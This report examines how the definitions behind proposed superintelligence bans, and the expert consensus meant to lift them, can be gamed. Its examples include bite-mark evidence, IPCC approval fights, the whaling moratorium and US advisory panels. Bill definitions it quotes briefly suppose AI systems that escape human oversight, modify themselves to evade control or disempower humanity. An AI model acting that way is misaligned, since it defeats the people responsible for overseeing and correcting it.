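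Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar in the summary of their bill. It covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill at the start of September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so readers had only these descriptions for three weeks. Accounts of the text itself suggest the stricter definition. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

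The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters because "superintelligence" usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only equal human reasoning, as Roll Call explains. One proposed definition of AGI, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, is an AI that can "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. Under the wording of the sponsors' summary, an AGI would already be a superintelligence.

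In the British bill, ControlAI defined a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill makes no comparison with human intelligence. The American bill has a similar alternative test, for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

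| Text | How capable the system must be | Over what range |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary of the US bill | Matches or exceeds humans | "A broad range" of domains or tasks |
| US bill, as Stan describes it | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks |
| FLI's announcement | Outperforms all humans | Most cognitive tasks |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
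| British bill | Can defeat the authorities and seriously damage national security | None specified |

The differences matter most for systems with uneven abilities, and the Center for AI Safety describes current models this way. Its framework scores an AI in ten areas of human cognition. A system might far outperform every human in eight of them and do badly in the other two. It would be a superintelligence under every definition in the table that compares AI with humans, except the Statement's. A developer could exploit the Statement's wording by leaving one harmless weakness unfixed, such as a poor grasp of images.

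The British test is harder to game in this way. To escape it, a developer would have to make its system less able to defeat the police and the army, which legislators would welcome. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow the government, so experts would have to infer the answer from weaker tests. The definition looks concrete but would leave much to their judgement. It could also cover a narrow program that can disable police networks but do little else, which few people would call superintelligent.

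A single word can greatly change which systems a definition covers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives a different definition, covering systems that can "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system would have to be capable of all three. A 2025 US Senate bill also combines several conditions, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*: long autonomous operation, performance that matches or exceeds that of humans across most domains, and the potential to modify itself to evade control.

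### Banning the steps toward it

Both bans also cover warning signs of superintelligence, and these may affect more systems than the main definitions do. The American bill would prohibit any system with one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of six listed traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If the sponsors' description is accurate, the bill would outlaw models already in use.

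A court might not read it that way, because "automate" could mean doing all AI research without people, and a press release isn't a statute. Casar has also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Still, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A prosecutor could argue that this is what "greatly accelerate" means.

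The British bill lists dangerous skills, and the government can add to the list by regulation if Parliament approves. Any new skill must be one that people could reasonably regard as a sign that a superintelligence is near. A minister could therefore widen the ban, or decline to, for years without changing the definition of superintelligence.

President Trump has used the word even more broadly. On 22 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the next day, though nothing suggests that Trump was trying to undermine it. But if the public adopted his usage, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on chatbots, and a poll about it would no longer measure support for the Statement's narrower demand.

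### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once made a large amount of money depend on the meaning of a similar term, AGI. Microsoft had funded OpenAI in return for rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Under their original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that followed. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

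In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel was a sensible answer to OpenAI's conflict of interest, but the companies didn't say when they announced it who would choose its members or what definition of AGI the members would apply. A panel told to look for $100 billion in profits would answer a different question from one told to look for human-level reasoning.

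The companies revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of any finding of AGI. When such a finding could still end the payments, OpenAI had a financial reason to want a low bar for AGI, but under a ban it would want a high bar for superintelligence.

### Bite marks and the "particular field"

The meaning of "consensus" depends first on whose agreement counts. American courts have struggled with this question since *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded the results of an early lie detector. The judges required a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance just one of several factors in federal courts, but some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the *Frye* test.

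From the 1970s, courts across the country admitted testimony from forensic dentists who matched bite marks on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth. If the "particular field" is bite-mark analysis, acceptance is almost guaranteed, because the field consists mostly of people who believe in the method. A dentist who thinks it is worthless has little reason to become a certified analyst.

Scientists from outside the field reached a different conclusion. The US National Academy of Sciences reported in 2009 that bitemark analysis lacked an adequate scientific basis for identifying one person and ruling out everyone else. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama found it far from meeting the standards for scientific validity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, reviewed the research and concluded in 2023 that the data didn't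 support the method's three main premises: that human front teeth are unique, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that analysts can read the pattern reliably.

The analysts accepted the method but often disagreed when they applied it. In a study presented in 2015, 39 certified analysts assessed whether each of 100 photographs of injuries contained enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite. They were unanimous on four. By then, courts had convicted innocent people using bite-mark evidence. An Arizona jury found Ray Krone guilty of murder in 1992, largely because an expert matched his teeth to a bite on the victim, and a judge sentenced him to death. DNA evidence cleared him ten years later.

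A superintelligence law could produce the same result by counting only specialists in a particular method of controlling AI. Suppose 90 of the 100 researchers who work on a method think it is reliable, but only 200 of the 500 other computer scientists able to check it think so. Support is 90% among the specialists and 48% across both groups. Both figures are accurate, so a drafter who knew them could determine whether the law finds a consensus by choosing which group it counts.

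Widening the pool doesn't always help. Most computer scientists know little about controlling advanced AI, just as most of the scientists in the Pew survey weren't experts on food safety. The forensic reviews deserved more weight than the analysts' opinion because the reviewers knew how to measure a method's error rate and didn't earn their living from bite-mark analysis.

Drafters must also decide how to count experts who have no opinion. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical standards, defines consensus as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Under that definition, an expert with no opinion doesn't block consensus. On the earlier panel of 40, only five members had tested the model, so it could not reach a 90% threshold. If the law requires only that nobody sustains an objection, five favourable testers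 are enough, and a developer that chooses the testers almost completely controls the verdict.

### Telling a clarification from a trick

People often change a definition for good reasons, because a law's first wording rarely fits every case. To tell an honest clarification from gaming, it helps to know whether its author fixed the definition before knowing the results, and who gains from the change. The Delaney Clause does well on both counts, because Congress wrote it decades before anyone proposed to withdraw Red No. 3 and no rival dye maker was involved. It may be a bad rule, but the FDA didn't invent it to justify withdrawing the dye.

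A change that fails both tests deserves a closer look, but it can still be right. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It had changed the rule after learning the results, and makers of diet drinks gained. But researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process specific to rats, and Congress removed the label in 2000. Sweden's reviewers likewise turned "absolutely safe" into a dose limit only after the power companies had given them a plan to judge, but the limit was still a reasonable standard.

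The definition of AGI is harder to classify. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls it a "constantly moving goalpost", because people revise the criteria as AI systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence. These revisions can be honest, since a program that wins at chess and can do nothing else shows that chess was a poor test. But under a ban on superintelligence, each upward revision would keep another generation of systems legal, so developers would gain from raising the threshold and supporters of the ban from lowering it. When Sanders and Casar listed the automation of AI research as a forbidden trait, they already believed that current models had it. They said so openly, so legislators can vote on the bill knowing what its sponsors think it covers.

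The timing of a definition is a weaker test of honesty when one side sees the results first. A developer that has privately tested its next model could propose a definition of superintelligence that the model narrowly misses, months before anyone else sees the scores. The company would appear to the public to have fixed the definition before knowing the results. To judge whether the proposal was honest, outsiders would need to know when the company ran its internal tests.

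## How governments obstruct and bargain over scientific assessments

Some international bodies deliberately let governments edit the reports that announce experts' findings, so a government that dislikes a finding can change the report instead of redefining "safe". The best-studied of these bodies is the IPCC, whose members are 195 governments. Volunteer scientists assess published research for it, and the governments decide by consensus, so one determined country can hold up almost any decision.

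Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report and nominate candidates to write it. Russia complained in March 2026 that the selection of authors for the current round had been unfair to it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Governments then comment on the drafts alongside outside experts. Authors must address every comment and respond in writing to each one on the first two drafts, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). At the end, delegates meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments also control the timetable and the budget.

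Governments have much less control over the chapters behind the summary. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without going through the text. According to a second IPCC fact sheet (2024), the only later changes allowed are minor edits and those needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary, which the IPCC must list in writing. Governments therefore can't delete a chapter's findings, though the wording they negotiate for the summary can lead to small changes in a chapter.

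Governments can still decide which findings most people see. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the approval sessions, describes how sentences from the summary are repeated in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations. Approval doesn't catch mistakes in the chapters. One chapter of the 2007 assessment wrongly predicted that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish within a few decades. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, this error was among the embarrassments that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

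In return for the power to approve every sentence of a summary, governments take some responsibility for the result. A minister can't easily dismiss the summary as the opinion of activists if the minister's own officials approved it.

### What governments have changed

The more countries review a sentence, the more likely it is that at least one will object. Delegates from 106 countries attended the IPCC's meeting in March 2026. If each country had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, only about a third of sentences would draw no objection. With all 195 countries present, 14% would.

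Governments' objections don't always succeed. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. Critics of one figure complained that it ignored other greenhouse gases. According to *Changing climate change*, delegates did approve the passage, though it was reportedly the last they agreed on. Its drafters had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they had prepared to defend it.

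In April 2014, delegates removed more from the summary on cutting emissions, including figures that grouped countries by income, which bore on who should make the cuts. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the text in his part of the summary. The full report kept the evidence. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group that wrote the report, regretted that governments hadn't agreed on more, particularly about how well past climate policies had worked. But he denied that they had turned the summary into one *by* policymakers, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

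The economist Richard Tol argues in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) that officials grudgingly accept warnings that their plans are too weak, but that the IPCC will struggle to judge whether past policies succeeded as long as the governments responsible for them approve its reports.

Governments also press authors earlier, through review comments. In October 2021 the BBC and Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, reported on leaked comments about a draft on cutting emissions. Saudi Arabia wanted the authors to remove phrases about the need for urgent action. Brazil and Argentina, both large beef exporters, objected to passages in favour of eating less meat. The summary that governments approved in April 2022 refers to "balanced, sustainable healthy diets" and mentions plant-based foods only in a footnote. The leaked comments show what the governments wanted,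 but the authors might have chosen that wording anyway.

In March 2023 delegates spent a week negotiating the summary of the IPCC's whole sixth assessment. Much of the draft repeated earlier reports in the same assessment word for word, so delegates argued mostly about which findings mattered most, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from the Bulletin's record that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the message.

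Anecdotes like these overrepresent the worst fights, so Katharine Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments. Government review and approval lengthened recent summaries by 17–53%, according to *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*. *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016) reports that the text usually grew unless the subject was politically sensitive. Governments therefore seem mostly to add explanations and qualifications, and to make their cuts on the few subjects that divide them. But length doesn't show whether a summary became more cautious.

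Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that reports can become biased when authors and governments share a nationality. Their evidence comes from government comments on the draft of the 2022 summary. If they are right, a government's influence depends partly on how many of its nominees become authors, which is settled years before anyone debates the wording.

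### Global Environment Outlook without a summary

Governments can also refuse to approve any summary. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the Global Environment Outlook every five or six years. For the seventh edition, 287 scientists from 82 countries wrote more than 1,200 pages. UNEP says governments had helped set the report's scope and budget and had suggested experts. In late October 2025, their delegates met for five days in Nairobi but failed to approve the summary. UNEP launched the report without it on 9 December.

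eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* describes minutes, seen by the news agency AFP, that show Saudi Arabia and the United States opposing references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. The United States took little part. One participant quoted in e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* said the Americans joined by teleconference at the very end to announce that they disagreed with most of the report. A consensus rule allows a delegation to block the result even if it missed the discussion.

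Henri Rueff, one of the lead authors, said in an interview that the rule lets a few delegations block progress "through procedural rather than evidential objections" (Allheilig, *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*). In his experience, the scientists themselves had few disagreements. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, defended governments' right to dissent and said that the integrity of the report was beyond question.

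Losing the summary didn't remove any evidence, since UNEP published all the chapters, along with an executive summary that governments had not negotiated. But when environment ministers and officials met that December, delegates couldn't agree on how to reflect the report in their decisions, and they left it out of the decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy. The ministers did welcome the report's launch in their declaration, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

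### Whether approval makes findings timid or usable

Critics of government approval say it makes scientific findings too cautious, because the country with the most to lose can veto anything stronger. Defenders say findings without government support go unused. Chris Field, who co-authored Mach's study, called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. He had co-chaired one of the groups that put a summary through the process, so he was partly judging his own work.

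The critics are right about the 2014 cuts, which concerned which countries emit most and whether their policies and treaties work. Governments have obvious reasons to avoid both subjects. Their case is weaker for physical science. Delegates kept the carbon budget even though several large countries disliked it. The IPCC's underestimates of sea-level rise came from the chapters, which governments don't edit, so government approval can't explain most of that error.

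The Global Environment Outlook lost its summary and then its place in UNEP's strategy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim, made by defenders of government approval, that findings need approval to be used. Governments that oppose a phase-out of fossil fuels had reason to resist the report at both meetings, and might have kept it out of the strategy even if they had grudgingly approved a summary in October. Approval doesn't bind governments for long either. In October 2018 they approved an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" it.

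Legislators may not absorb what their governments approve. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British parliamentarians overestimated how long the world has before greenhouse gas emissions must peak. Their government had approved the 2022 summary that gives the date. Approval probably helps diplomats most, because they can cite a sentence the other side has already accepted.

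On this evidence, government approval produces a shared text that leaves out whatever divides governments most. That may be acceptable in a report on glaciers, but it would be a serious problem for a consensus condition. Governments would be divided over whether a banned technology had become safe, and a summary that left out that question would keep the ban in place.

### Delay through the calendar and the budget

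A government can also delay a finding until it is too late to be useful. In 2028 countries will complete a "global stocktake" of their progress under the Paris Agreement, which is meant to inform their next targets. The IPCC is writing its seventh assessment, but governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when its three main reports should appear. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options they had by the end of the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa.

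| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many rich countries and small island states want all three reports before the stocktake ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a later date for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. They say developing countries need more time to review the drafts, and that reviews shouldn't be scheduled back to back or clash with other climate meetings.

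Saudi Arabia sells oil and would benefit if the stocktake included less about fossil fuels, but the argument for delay has some merit. A ministry with two climate specialists can't review thousands of pages as fast as one with fifty, and even the fastest option would deliver only the report on climate science before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. However, the Cook Islands, Samoa and Belize also have very small governments, and they consider the faster schedule long enough. Limited capacity therefore can't be the whole explanation for wanting a delay.

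The dispute has spread to matters that used to be routine. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia and India insisted on removing an annex about a workshop on climate tipping points, although it was attached to a progress report that didn't need approval. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, kept the annex and moved on without the usual formal acknowledgement of the report. Governments also failed to approve the minutes of three earlier meetings. Germany and France wanted the minutes to make clear who had said what. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India answered that under a consensus rule it doesn't matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. Minutes without those details make it harder for outsiders to tell whether two countries objected or governments were evenly split.

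The budget has become part of the bargaining, because some countries oppose any spending plan that would favour one timetable. Without an approved budget, the IPCC's secretariat can't spend even the money it has. The fund was already shrinking, and the United States, which had withdrawn from the IPCC, was no longer contributing (Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026)). At an online meeting in early December 2026, governments agreed on part of a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that fewer than ten African countries took part, after more than 30 had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the climate science group, called this "misleading" because of the difficult conditions attached (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).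 Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March 2027.

### The whaling moratorium and its scientific review

The IPCC only advises governments, but the International Whaling Commission can set binding limits. In 1982, after whaling countries had ignored scientists' warnings for decades and nearly wiped out several species, the Commission adopted a ban that set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. It promised to keep the ban "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

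The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its rules, so two switched votes would have defeated the ban. The Commission's membership had roughly doubled in the previous few years, and environmental campaigners had encouraged states that opposed whaling to join, including some with no whaling industry.

The Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban on all commercial whaling, but it took the promised review seriously and spent years developing a method for setting catch limits. This method, the Revised Management Procedure, uses only estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. Scientists designed five competing versions and simulated a century of whaling under each, with errors in the data and pessimistic assumptions about how fast whales breed. The chosen version allows no catch from a stock that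 has fallen below 54% of its original size and is designed to keep stocks at about 72% in the long run, a target the Commission itself had chosen.

The committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British zoologist who chaired the committee, resigned, asking in his letter what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt". In 1994 the Commission accepted the procedure but decided not to use it until members had agreed on rules for inspecting whaling ships. Talks on those rules broke down in 2006.

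Governments had good reason to demand inspection. From late 1993, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they had reported. The procedure relied on catch records, which inspectors could help to keep accurate. But many of the governments asking for inspection opposed commercial whaling under any rules, so stricter rules would probably not have changed their votes. They had a respectable ethical case that people shouldn't kill whales for profit, but the 1982 decision hadn't mentioned it, and the scientists had spent a decade on a question whose answer no longer affected the outcome.

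Japan recruited members too. It gave fisheries aid to Caribbean, African and Pacific states, many of which joined and voted with it. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official told Australian television that his country used promises of aid to win support, though the government denied buying votes. Even landlocked countries took part. Mongolia and Mali sided with Japan, while Austria and Switzerland sided with its opponents.

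In 2006 Japan and its allies won a vote in the International Whaling Commission, 33 to 32, for a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. Lifting the moratorium would have taken three-quarters of the votes, or 49 of the 65. Adopting it in 1982 had required the same share, but now that it was in place, opponents of whaling needed just over a quarter of the votes to keep it.

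At Florianópolis in Brazil in September 2018, Japan proposed a committee to oversee sustainable whaling and an easier voting rule. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Members instead voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium and added restoring whale populations to their pre-industrial levels to the Commission's role. This raised the goal from about 72% of a stock's original size to 100%. A hunted stock will almost never be as large as an unhunted one, so under that standard no evidence about a stock's health could justify hunting it. With the declaration, most members were at least open about what they wanted, unlike in the refusals of the 1990s.

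That December, Japan announced it would leave the Commission, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. Norway had been hunting commercially since 1993 under its treaty right to object to the ban. The moratorium has still protected far more whales than the old quotas did, and several species have partly recovered. But whaling countries never had a way to get the ban lifted through the scientific review, however good their evidence, and the largest of them eventually stopped accepting the Commission's authority.

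The clause required the Commission only to consider other limits. In Kyoto, members kept to the letter of the 1982 decision because it didn't oblige them to follow the advice they had asked for. A superintelligence law that told a legislature to review its ban in the light of scientific advice would leave developers in the same position as the whalers, because the legislature could reject that advice.

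### Governments and the scientific panels on AI

The UN General Assembly created an assessment body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and limited it to non-military uses of AI. It has 40 members, who began three-year terms on 12 February 2026 (Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). The secretary-general proposed the members as a single list, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and most of America's allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

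The Assembly can decide by majority, so the American vote against the appointments only recorded an objection. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked them. Governments also don't approve the panel's reports line by line, so they have fewer chances to bargain over wording than they do at the IPCC.

The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. A government that disliked a later finding could dismiss it by pointing to his signature on the Statement on Superintelligence, although one co-chair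 can't dictate what 40 experts conclude.

In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance that backed the panel and the UN's new dialogue on AI governance (РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026)). The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Support for the panel looked weaker than before, but European governments had backed it in February, so their opposition probably had more to do with the draft or its sponsor than with the scientists. Governments can withhold support from a panel because of who is defending it, even if none of them disputes its findings.

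Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers, but the writers decide what it says. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that it had declined to back the second, which was still published in February 2026. By contrast, American opposition had helped to block the summary of the Global Environment Outlook.

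This independence has a drawback. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. The United States has no part in either AI report and can ignore both. Most of the leading developers are also based there, so it could do more damage by keeping their test results from the panel than by disputing a report's wording.

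Some governments may eventually make their support conditional on the IPCC's rule, which would let each government remove statements from the panel's summary. A country with leading developers might delete a warning, and a country far behind might delete a finding that superintelligence could be built safely. Under a ban, only the second deletion would affect the law, and a single government could make it, just as Washington or Beijing could block an amendment under the MIRI draft treaty.

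## Safeguards for expert bodies and how each can itself be gamed

A law could let an expert panel publish without governments' approval, which would stop them from deleting its findings, but they might then ignore the findings more readily. Other safeguards involve similar trade-offs, and several have created new ways to control or paralyse an expert body.

### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosure lets readers discount advice from panel members with a financial interest, though it doesn't keep those members off the panel. It helps only if readers know how much to discount and the advisers don't change their advice in response. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars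 closely. Some advisers earned more if the students' estimates were high.

These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their interest was secret, and about $24 when they knew the students would learn of it. Students who were told of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and they earned less than students who were not told. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that disclosure makes them feel free to do so because the listener has had fair warning.

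The effect may be weaker among scientists on a panel, because they have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check their claims. In a later study, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often avoided them when they could. Disclosure therefore probably works best before an appointment, when an expert can still sell shares or turn down a grant.

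Critics can also use disclosures against honest members. In *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service*, Kraak (2023) objects that a study of a US dietary guidelines panel listed members' industry ties without context, so readers couldn't judge how serious each tie was.

### Excluding people with conflicts

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest spares readers from guessing how much to discount their views, but agencies often make exceptions. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* covers 34 meetings of an FDA panel on stomach and bowel drugs. Members with conflicts cast 32% of the votes in 1996–2000 and about 10% in 2016–2020, and all of them had waivers. More than half of these conflicts involved a competitor of the company seeking approval, so a rule covering only financial ties to the applicant would have missed most of them.

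Israel's vaccine panel uses a narrower rule, described in *The National Immunization Technical Advisory Group in Israel*. A member who runs trials of a vaccine may present data on it but may not join the discussion or vote. The member may discuss the same manufacturer's other vaccines but not vote on them. This lets the panel use the expert's knowledge without counting her vote. A similar rule would suit a field like AI, where insiders know the most.

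Officials can abuse rules that exclude experts with conflicts of interest by choosing which conflicts count. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone holding one of the agency's research grants from its 22 advisory committees. The ban removed academics but left industry employees eligible. Pruitt said it would make members more independent, and a scientist might hesitate to contradict an agency that pays for her laboratory. But Judge Tatel (2020) explains in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler* that federal ethics rules already let grant holders advise on general questions. The same rules let a drug company's chemist advise on standards for all trials of a type of vaccine.

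It also removed some of the best-informed candidates. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) notes that competition for EPA grants is intense, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields.

Two district courts initially sided with the EPA, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, but a New York court ruled against it in February 2020. That court struck down the exclusion on 15 April, and six days later the federal appeals court in Washington reversed one of the EPA's wins. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* reports that the appeals court faulted the agency for not reasonably explaining the change. A better-explained exclusion might have survived. The New York ruling also didn't require the EPA to reopen any committee's membership, and by then the directive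 had been in force for two and a half years.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went further on 9 June 2025 by dismissing all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025), he said he was doing so to avoid conflicts of interest. At his confirmation hearing he had claimed that 97% of members had financial conflicts. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that an average of 6.2% had reported any such conflicts since 2016. AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows* reports that the share fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024.

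The 97% figure seems to come from a 2009 audit, which found at least one omission in 97% of the disclosure forms from advisers across the whole agency. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* says only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported potential conflicts. Members fill in these forms themselves and may leave things out, but there is no evidence for a figure near 97%.

Kennedy's second reason was that without the removals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028 (article quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee*). Concern about conflicts might have justified removing one member, but removing the other 16 makes more sense as a way to get a majority.

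### Legal duties of balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of US advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's work. It also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups used this law to challenge Kennedy's new committee.

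On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their challenge to the new federal vaccine advisory committee (ACIP). According to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Appointments had usually taken about two years, but Kennedy named the first new members two days after dismissing the old ones. Murphy suspended 13 appointments and all three of the new committee's votes to change vaccine policy. His ruling was preliminary, so the case is still undecided.

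The order stopped an unbalanced committee from acting, but it left the country without a working one. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that ACIP had not met since the ruling when an appeals court heard the case on 6 October. The government challenged only the block on its appointees, and the court's chief judge complained that Murphy hadn't explained why the law justified that block. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), had accused him of freezing "the architecture of the national immunization system". They were defending the dismissals that led to the lawsuit, but they were right that the process had stopped. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) described the same impasse in November.

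For vaccines, the impasse restored the June 2024 recommendations. If only a balanced panel could lift a ban, a similar court order would keep the ban in place, and opponents of lifting it would not have to persuade any experts.

An official who can rewrite the standard for balance can make an unbalanced panel comply with it. Murphy judged ACIP's balance partly by the committee's charter and membership plan, which the health department writes. The government dropped its general requirement for such plans in December 2025, and ACIP now has a new charter. Critics say this charter could let Kennedy further restrict access to vaccines (CIDRAP, *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*).

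The Energy Department ignored the 1972 law altogether. Its secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, whose July 2025 report questioned the severity of global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The administration used the report to support its proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. Wright had formed the group to "provide clarity and balance". An official can also abuse the idea of balance, then, by presenting a panel of dissenters as a correction to everyone else.

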